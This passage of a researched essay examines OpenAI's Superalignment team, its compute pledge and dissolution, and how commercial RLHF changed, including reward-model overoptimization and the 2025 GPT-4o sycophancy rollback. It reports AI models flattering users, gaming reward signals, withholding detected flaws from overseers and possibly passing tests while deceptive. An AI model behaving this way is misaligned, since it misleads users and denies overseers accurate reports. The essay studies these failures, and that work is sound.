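The results were much worse for reward models. On ChatGPT data, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%. The researchers concluded that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The result supported what RLHF's inventors had expected, and it came from the study's only task taken directly from OpenAI's product.

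The experiment differed from the real problem in ways the researchers acknowledged. A strong model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because human errors appear throughout its training text. The language tasks also covered things people had written about, so GPT-4 may have already learned good answers. The study showed that researchers could make progress on a version of the problem, but not that weak supervision would be enough for superintelligence.

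The work on critics began before the team had its new name. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also compared how well a model could recognize a flawed answer with how often it described the flaw. Leike told Filan that a large difference would be worrying because the model would have detected problems that it did not report to its overseers. Saunders and colleagues found that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out.

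McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended this to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe them, then used RLHF to train a critic to find such bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

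OpenAI published this study in June 2024, a month after it dissolved the team, and said it was starting to bring similar critics into its labeling process. So scalable oversight was beginning to have a commercial use. Leike co-wrote the study but had left OpenAI by then.

The group also tried to automate interpretability. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Leike told Filan that the explanations were generally not very good, since most neurons don't do anything a person can easily describe. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a second network to break GPT-4's activity into 16 million simpler patterns. But when they replaced that activity with a reconstruction made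 only from the patterns, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

These studies are good evidence that the team had access to OpenAI's best models, as the protection argument predicts. An academic group in 2023 could not have retrained GPT-4 on labels of its choice or studied the activity inside it. But the team had planned for much larger experiments. A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that a lack of computing power had stopped the team's more ambitious ideas.

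### Did OpenAI deliver the computing power?

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune on May 21, 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never provided anything close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but Kahn's sources said leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

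The pledge was also vague. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI's supply of compute in July 2023 was 100 units, the team should have received about 17 units in its first ten months on the first reading, 4 on the second, and 1 to 2 on the third.

According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. That would be far too little to meet the pledge on the first reading and probably too little on the second. Much depends on which total the percentage refers to. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one.

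The third reading could explain why the team used little computing power early on, but not why OpenAI refused its requests. The team's plan began with small experiments and ended with thousands of automated researchers, so it would naturally use most of its computing power late, and Leike had said that the team had no method ready to scale. But if the company intended to eventually spend a fifth of its 2023 supply on the problem, it could have approved requests from researchers who had experiments to run and were using only a small part of that amount.

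Kahn's sources were anonymous, and those who had been on the team had an interest in how people explained its end. But Leike made the same basic complaint publicly under his own name, so the claim of a shortage does not depend on anonymous sources alone. Departing employees could keep their vested equity only by signing an agreement that let OpenAI take it back if they criticized the company, so silence from other former team members is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Altman said that he had not known about the provision for taking back equity, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

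Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, produced sworn testimony about the company's leaders but was poorly suited to settling this dispute. Musk claimed that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

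There is strong evidence that the team received far less than most people would have expected from the announcement. It is harder to say whether OpenAI literally broke the pledge, because the company had four years to keep it and had never explained how it would count what the team received.

### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He did not criticize the company. In a statement reproduced by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

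Leike resigned the same week and explained why on Friday, May 17. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He said that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. He also thought the team had too little say over the company's work. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, reported that these disagreements had brought Leike to a "breaking point". Goldman reported that Leike urged his colleagues to change the company's culture and said he was counting on them.

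Ten months into the team's planned four years, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on it that it was disbanding the group and giving them other work at the company. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization so that they wouldn't be isolated.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing, world-class security, "a very tight feedback loop", and harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn read this as a shift away from theoretical work on making future models safe and toward testing models already in development.

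Their reply defended a reasonable way of doing safety research. Researchers learn faster from models they can test, as Amodei argued in 2017 and the InstructGPT team argued later. But much of Superalignment's published work was experimental too, and it used GPT-4. The reply also didn't address the complaint that leaders had refused the team computing power for its experiments.

### How much did the board crisis matter?

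The most obvious alternative explanation for the team's end is the November 2023 crisis. Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman and told him himself. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and the company rehired Altman within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, though he remained an employee until the following May. Some reports said he kept leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no role in directing it after Thanksgiving.

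Five of those sources said the team's trouble getting computing power worsened after the crisis. One disagreed and said the problem had existed from the beginning. The accounts are compatible if the team was already short of computing power in the summer and had even more trouble getting it in the winter. They differ in how much blame falls on ordinary competition for resources, since the team had existed for less than five months when the crisis began.

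Relations between Sutskever and Altman had broken down much earlier. In May 2026 Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Whatever the merits of the research, the Superalignment arrangement was therefore fragile from the start, because one of the team's two leaders was already considering how to remove the chief executive when OpenAI announced the team and made its pledge in July 2023.

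The crisis did have some connection to commerce, however. Fortune (2023) reported that anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that AI safety was central to the crisis, and that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialize products and how to reduce harm to the public. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former doctoral adviser, later said that Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and Altman did not. Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and he did not mention that the company under Altman had publicly promised those resources. In his testimony, Sutskever emphasized honesty more than the pace of product releases.

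Sutskever's eventual departure also had another cause. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said in an October 2025 deposition that he had left because he had "a big new vision", which became his company Safe Superintelligence. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence than Leike's about how OpenAI treated the team.

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. Leike had co-led the InstructGPT project, so he should have had some influence too if commercial success gave alignment researchers lasting influence. He stayed for about six months after Sutskever stopped working, and the shortage of computing power got worse. Whatever protection the team had seems to have depended more on Sutskever's standing as a founder than on the commercial value of RLHF.

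The crisis can explain why the Superalignment team lost its advocate. But if OpenAI had needed the team's work, it would have had reason to keep supplying the team even while the company's leaders were fighting. Other teams ran RLHF by then, so OpenAI could refuse Superalignment's requests without putting ChatGPT at risk.

### The technique or the agenda?

RLHF itself needed no protection by this time, because OpenAI's products depended on it whatever happened to the Superalignment team.

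About 20 people worked on the long-horizon agenda with one of the world's most capable models, the company publicized their goal, and outside researchers could apply for grants. OpenAI probably could not have offered all this without a successful product to pay for it. But these resources took little away from the rest of the company, because the model was already built and the grants did not use processors that product teams wanted. The team had much less success when it asked for processors, which were scarce. It also grew by only about five people, while Leike was describing a practical alignment effort of a hundred or more.

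The protection did not keep the researchers at OpenAI either. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The weak-to-strong study was only eight months old, and five of its 12 authors had now left, counting Sutskever and Leike. Bills, first author on the work on explaining neurons, had also left.

The commercial boom clearly produced a larger promise of computing power for alignment, but there is no good evidence that it produced a large increase in what this work received. Leike had said that the pledge was far more than a threefold increase over earlier spending on alignment, so the earlier level was well under 7% of the 2023 supply. If the team really received 1–2%, that could have been either an increase or a decrease. Ten months of generous access was plausibly still more than the agenda would have had if RLHF had never sold, though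 OpenAI already had a team working on future alignment problems before ChatGPT.

Commercial value also makes it more expensive to delay a release for safety reasons. In his interview with Filan, Leike imagined a model that could earn a billion dollars a week if released. Some experts are worried about it, but their tests are inconclusive, so the company waits a week and then another while the pressure to release it grows. He thought the remedy was to become very good at measuring how aligned a model is. That was part of his team's research, and the company in this scenario would need it most when a delay would lose the most revenue.

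OpenAI has since been willing to accept a substantial alignment tax for systems it was already building. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The figure happens to match the Superalignment pledge, but the computing power serves a different purpose. Monitoring addresses risks from models that OpenAI is training or using now, so its leaders can see the benefit, whereas the 2023 pledge committed them to set aside processors for a problem that their models did not yet have.

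## Did product work draw the researchers toward near-term problems?

People who think RLHF's success hurt the long-horizon research complain about computing power, but they also say that this success drew the team toward product work. This could have happened in at least four ways, and each would have left different evidence.

Product launches could take up researchers' time because launch deadlines take priority over other work. If so, researchers who work on long-term problems should appear in product credits and publish less around each launch.

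The company could also hire mainly for product skills, such as running data collection or preparing models for release. The team would then change even if none of its existing members changed their minds, and the change would be visible in lists of new staff.

Researchers could start judging their work by how often users prefer the result, because that is easy to measure. Their papers would then report preference rates and contain little about cases where users misjudge an answer.

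Finally, "alignment" could come to mean anything that improves the assistant. The team could then report steady progress while the problems it expected in future systems stayed unsolved. One sign would be projects that OpenAI called alignment but a product team would have done anyway.

### How OpenAI divided its researchers in 2022

The best account from before ChatGPT is by Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT. He posted *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* on LessWrong in August 2022, when he was still an employee and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft. He estimated that about 100 researchers worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Alignment therefore had about a fifth of the researchers and, because researchers made up around half of the organization, about a tenth of all staff.

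Hilton said that the practical and scalable alignment teams worked closely together, but not how many of the 30 belonged to each. He gave four examples of recent alignment research: the models that critique summaries, the book-summarizing project, InstructGPT and WebGPT. The first two dealt with work that people struggle to judge, while InstructGPT was a product and WebGPT led to one.

When a reader asked who the 30 were, Hilton replied that they worked on projects like these four, and that he had excluded staff working on commercial activities. One critic guessed that OpenAI had the equivalent of only about 10 people working full-time on safety, because the critic counted InstructGPT and WebGPT as capabilities research. The critic wrote that the main point of InstructGPT was to make the API more useful to customers. Another participant objected that this was a guess about motives, and that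 several InstructGPT authors cared a lot about safety. The critic admitted surprise that people driven by safety had done so much of the work on WebGPT.

The two sides largely agreed about what the researchers were doing but disagreed about what to call it. If the critic's figure is close, then three months before ChatGPT came out, as much as two-thirds of the work that Hilton called alignment was already useful mainly for products, so a mass-market chatbot can't have been the cause.

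Other details in Hilton's post count against the idea that the company pushed researchers toward products. He wrote that leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left research directions to the researchers. Sutskever had recently started spending half his time on safety, almost a year before OpenAI announced Superalignment. The post also describes a loss of long-horizon work unrelated to any product launch. Most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped after Chris Olah, who led it, left and cofounded Anthropic. Several members of his team stayed, but most of them moved to other work.

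Hilton thought that OpenAI should focus more on alignment, and that extra research on scalable alignment in particular would do society much more good than extra capabilities research. In March 2026 he added a note to the post saying that many of its claims no longer held and that he had abandoned many of its opinions. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders tended to make misleading statements. His head counts are still useful as rough estimates for 2022, but his reassurances about the leadership are now weak evidence.

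### What former team members said

Former members knew different parts of the team. Lowe led the practical half, so work on current models was his job, not a distraction from it. He still took the long-term problem seriously, as his early 2023 warning about deceptive models showed.

Carroll Wainwright, who had worked on InstructGPT and GPT-4, also knew the practical side. When Leike resigned, Fortune (2024) quoted Wainwright's tribute: "No one pushed harder than he did to make AGI safe and beneficial." Wainwright had worked with Leike for two and a half years, since about the end of 2021. The tribute suggests that people on the product side still saw Leike as committed to the long-term goal, but it is little evidence of how the team spent its time.

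William Saunders belonged to the other half, the scalable team. According to his Alignment Forum profile, he joined the alignment team in 2021 and worked on critiques, then on using language models to explain the features inside other models. He was promoted to manage four people who studied how those features behave in context, and they released an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. He resigned in February 2024. ChatGPT launched in the middle of his three years at OpenAI, and he seems to have kept working on long-horizon problems throughout. His record is evidence against the idea that product launches pulled the scalable team away from its research, though it covers only him and his small group.

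Saunders thought OpenAI had the wrong priorities. According to Windows Central, he told a podcast in July 2024 that when the company released things, its priorities were "more like a product company". He said he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo program or the Titanic. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" was also about the company's priorities. In these remarks, neither man said that managers had moved researchers from long-term problems onto ChatGPT.

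Many researchers left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there from 2022 to April 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the departures as slow, steady and uncoordinated. They shrank the long-term research effort, but they were not moves into product work.

### Whom did OpenAI hire?

The evidence on hiring is thin. OpenAI added far more people for product training than for Superalignment, but that doesn't show that Superalignment started recruiting people for their product skills.

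In 2022, Hilton had the impression that only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe), though the proportion was larger in safety roles. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on governance, wrote in *What just happened?* (2026) that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined. He thought that most people who had joined before him cared less about prestige, but that similar emotional drives had still distorted their reasoning.

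A company that competes for researchers also has a reason to support some long-horizon work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) argues that customers may never notice good interpretability research but skilled AI researchers will, so it helps with recruitment. Competition for researchers could therefore protect long-horizon research that scientists admire, even when it does nothing for the product.

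### When the assistant improves, has alignment improved?

Human preference was the main measure of success for InstructGPT. The critic in the discussion of Hilton's post said this measure was not close to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The scalable team mostly used other measures, such as how many flaws people found with a model's help, though its study of code critics also reported which critiques people preferred. User preference seems to have guided the practical half's work without dominating the scalable team's.

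Ngo argues more broadly that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He calls the papers that led to InstructGPT impressive engineering, but thinks a farsighted person trying only to advance capabilities would have done very little differently.

Ngo's best example is WebGPT, which he remembers Schulman presenting as an alignment project because a model able to look things up would be more honest. That argument attracted researchers who cared about alignment, including Hilton, Jeff Wu and Saunders. A researcher who was around the team at the time later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". If that description is right, even people from the scalable side worked on ChatGPT's predecessor because they thought it was alignment research.

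Participants in the 2022 discussion disagreed about how much WebGPT mattered. One pointed out that researchers at Facebook had published work on a language model that could use a search engine about six months before WebGPT. That earlier work makes it less likely that WebGPT sped up the field. It also suggests that companies would have connected models to search engines without help from alignment researchers, who could have used the time for something else.

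Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that commercially valuable research can still be alignment research. He argued that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell. He also expected methods that work on deeper problems to improve current models. Marks is right that a product benefit doesn't disqualify the work, but a better product is also poor evidence of progress on the deeper problems, so researchers have to measure that progress separately.

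People in the field can still distinguish how models behave now from the problems that worried the inventors of RLHF. On present behavior, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their specification, the written account of how they should behave. It adds that the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes of greater capabilities, which is closer to the inventors' concern.

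### What the companies published

Published papers are a way to check these impressions. Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and used a program to search the titles on a preprint server for relevant terms. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked for the company. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the category that fit best, then used a language model to check their choices.

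| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (reliable behavior on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
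| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

This seems to fit the diversion argument, because the largest category is the one that had already produced a successful product, and the categories about misaligned future systems are nearly empty. Delaney and colleagues think incentives explain some of this. RLHF makes models more helpful and less likely to embarrass their developer. Research on power-seeking may make them less helpful, because an agent that avoids gaining power could be worse at long, complicated tasks.

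The largest category combines near-term and long-horizon work. It covers ordinary RLHF along with debate, amplification and OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, so a company could publish only long-horizon work and still appear to specialize in human feedback. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would concentrate on the methods in this category that were ready to use, since these bring benefits sooner and more reliably, but they did not split the 31 papers to test this.

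The study also combines 11 months before ChatGPT with 20 months after it, so its totals can't show whether priorities changed. The totals cover three companies together and don't describe any one of them. Anthropic, for example, wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may have more to do with its values and history than with commercial incentives.

The counts are uncertain. An error in the code excluded some papers from the first version, and the researchers published a correction in September 2024. When Stein-Perlman shared the study on LessWrong (*IAPS*, 2024), a reader named Arthur Conmy checked the area he knew and assumed that all the data were fairly noisy. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compared three companies by counting the posts about their research. Finke thought the analysis's biggest fault was giving every post equal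 weight, and suggested counting preprints and weighting them by the number of authors or another measure of effort.

Companies also keep some research secret. Delaney and colleagues noted that robustness results could help attackers, and that work that improves both safety and capabilities could help competitors. In his exchange with Ngo, Marks said he had recently been publishing less. Some of his work applied obvious techniques to Anthropic's own training system, some involved company secrets, and some made the models more valuable, so he would have had to argue with colleagues about releasing it.

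These reasons for not publishing apply mostly to work on current models, whereas interpretability papers are fairly safe to publish. The unpublished research is therefore probably more product-focused than what was published, so the published papers may make the companies look more interested in long-term problems than they were.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's own publications offer a closer test. These are its main studies of long-horizon problems from 2018 to the month after it dissolved Superalignment:

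- 2018: debate and iterated amplification
- 2021: summarizing whole books in stages
- 2022, before ChatGPT: models that critique summaries, and a study of overoptimization with Schulman
- 2023: using GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2
- December 2023: training strong models on a weaker model's labels
- 2024: the transformer debugger
- June 2024: finding simpler patterns in GPT-4's activity, and critics that look for bugs in code

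The list has three studies from the 23 months before ChatGPT and five releases from the 19 months after it. The list is incomplete and the projects varied in size, but it shows no sign that long-horizon work dwindled once OpenAI had a popular product. Interpretability work, which had mostly stopped at the end of 2020, resumed.

This fits the view that handing practical alignment to other teams freed the remaining researchers. One reason to expect that is Marks's argument that companies can often get product-facing alignment work from people who aren't mainly motivated by safety, so that work doesn't need the few people who want to study future systems. But OpenAI also enlarged the long-horizon team in 2023, so the extra output may have come from the added staff.

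The subjects of this research changed more than the amount. Debate and amplification disappear from the list after 2018, although the book project broke up its task in a similar way. Ngo knew of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and said that neither went very far. Critics were the form of scalable oversight that survived, and OpenAI could also use them to check its labelers' work. This is some evidence that commercial usefulness affected which long-horizon ideas received sustained attention, but the same thing would have happened if critics worked better than the alternatives.

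### Did the researchers need any persuading?

OpenAI's safety researchers, starting with Amodei, favored work on current models long before the company had customers. Ngo cites two recent books on the team's later move toward stronger models. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei said in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss their values with it. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalled that the team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI.

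Safety researchers were therefore already helping to build more capable models in 2019, because they thought alignment research required such models. A product can't have drawn them toward an approach they had already chosen, but it may have made that approach harder to abandon, since the same work now earned money and praise. Ngo thinks this happened at all the leading companies, and that researchers too easily invented reasons why whatever they wanted to do would help. He says he too was overly willing to believe Altman's argument that moving quickly toward AGI would make it safer.

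A participant in the 2022 discussion, who thought RLHF did nothing about the problems that could kill people, tried to argue for gradual work as its supporters would. In this argument, chipmakers reached ten-nanometer features by starting with ones about a millimeter across, which were fairly easy to make, and learning from each reduction in size rather than attacking every problem at once. Alignment researchers would likewise fix the models they have and move on to the next ones.

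The usual objection is that dangerous AI may behave well until it is too late to learn from its failures. Unlike a chip whose faults show up in the factory, a deceptive model could pass every test its developers give it. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, disputes OpenAI's claim that AI will develop continuously and that this makes trial and error safer. MIRI answers that being able to predict a dangerous situation does not make it safe. Both objections apply to developing AI gradually, whether or not anyone sells the result.

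Marks gave a scientific reason for starting with simple methods. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they might not have known whether the debating helped or whether the model had just benefited from human judgments, as it would under RLHF. He also saw practical reasons for safety researchers to spend time on production systems, where they notice simple fixes, learn how training affects a model's behavior in new situations, and find out how to add a safety measure quickly when the company needs one. He thought staff who could do both kinds of work should ideally rotate between them.

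Raemon, another participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay, cared more about what researchers had left undone. Raemon argued that companies will fix the problems they can see, because these hurt the product, so fixing them a few years early gains little. The important measure was how many years people spent on less visible problems with no commercial use. Another participant replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to want it fixed without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. In that case, early work on visible faults could still be useful, though less than it first appears.

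Raemon's test allows a rough comparison at OpenAI. Superalignment's 20 to 25 people worked together for about ten months, which is roughly 17 to 21 person-years. If Leike was right that practical alignment involved at least a hundred people, it used more than 80 person-years over the same period. The long-horizon team was too small to have supplied many of those people. The difference therefore shows where OpenAI added staff, but it is weak evidence of whether existing researchers changed course.

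## What did commercial use do to human-feedback training?

The product teams that took over RLHF also changed where the feedback came from. InstructGPT had learned from about 40 supervised contractors. By April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its training now included their reactions, which probably helped make that month's new version so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

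### From hired labelers to users, rules and tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was training ChatGPT by then. Training still began with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, some of them written by other models. Reinforcement learning then combined several rewards, based on such things as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give each reward.

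One of these rewards depended on whether the answer followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes post-training as aimed at the values in that constitution. With written rules, a company can state what it wants directly instead of relying on labelers' choices to convey it.

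Lambert points out that, despite RLHF's name, much of the feedback now comes from AI models. The blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic had used both human and AI feedback to train that model. A model can compare far more answers than a team of contractors can, but it may share the biases of the people whose judgments it learned from.

Users supply another kind of feedback when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Unlike the InstructGPT contractors, ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, with no instructions about what to value. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

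Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the result of a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on a piece of code, and the outcome is the reward. Lambert, whose team named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", says that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 popularized it in 2025. The approach doesn't use a reward model, so there is no learned imitation of human judgment to exploit, although a badly written test can still reward bad work. Lambert thinks the main difficulty is getting the improvement to carry over to other tasks. No program can check whether advice about a quarrel with a friend was wise, so developers still need someone's judgment for much of what a chatbot does.

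### Why quality falls while the score rises

Any reward based on judgment is open to overoptimization, the failure that Stiennon and colleagues had seen in summaries. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it more carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

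They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. Both produced the same general pattern. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

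reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the log-probability ratio in RLHF's drift penalty. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, picking the best of about 6 answers gives a d of 1 and a true score of 0.75. The best of about 150 gives a d of 2 and the highest possible score, 1. The best of about 22,000 gives a d of 3, and the score falls back to 0.75. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

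Gao and colleagues discussed several reasons why the two scores separate, the simplest of which is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, the top-scoring answers will be partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real, so under this model noise would slow the improvement without reversing it.

They attributed the reversal mainly to the language model producing answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good, and the language model will then keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT.

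Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. The drift penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance from the original model but not the gold score, so in effect it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times would add b × d × log k to the final score. A company with a popular product is well placed to do this, because its users keep producing new conversations to judge.

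But the benefit of more data shrinks quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 billion would make the improvement only about 41% larger.

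Real labelers can prefer an answer that only seems to be what they want, and more data can't fix that. Both experiments leave out this problem because the gold model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work and gave an example from the 2017 research on RLHF, in which a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### The GPT-4o update

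OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

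To see how this can happen, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user approval. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60, so training would favor flattery even though neither signal has changed.

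Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of math, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. The small share of users who got the new model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process.

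The warning came from expert testers, who talked to the model before launch. Some said its behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account, attributes the episode to lapses in quality control and says testers had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this "was the wrong call".

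The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they measured whether users liked the answers, as the new reward did. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

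OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities. These measures may prevent flattery that people soon tire of, but they still depend on what users like.

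### Later evidence on sycophancy and harm

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the drift penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and the reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher than the reward for correcting the user. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 54% if β is 0.5, and to about 76% if β is 0.25. With β at 0.5, a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach just 3%, so a model that strongly favors the correct answer before training has some protection.

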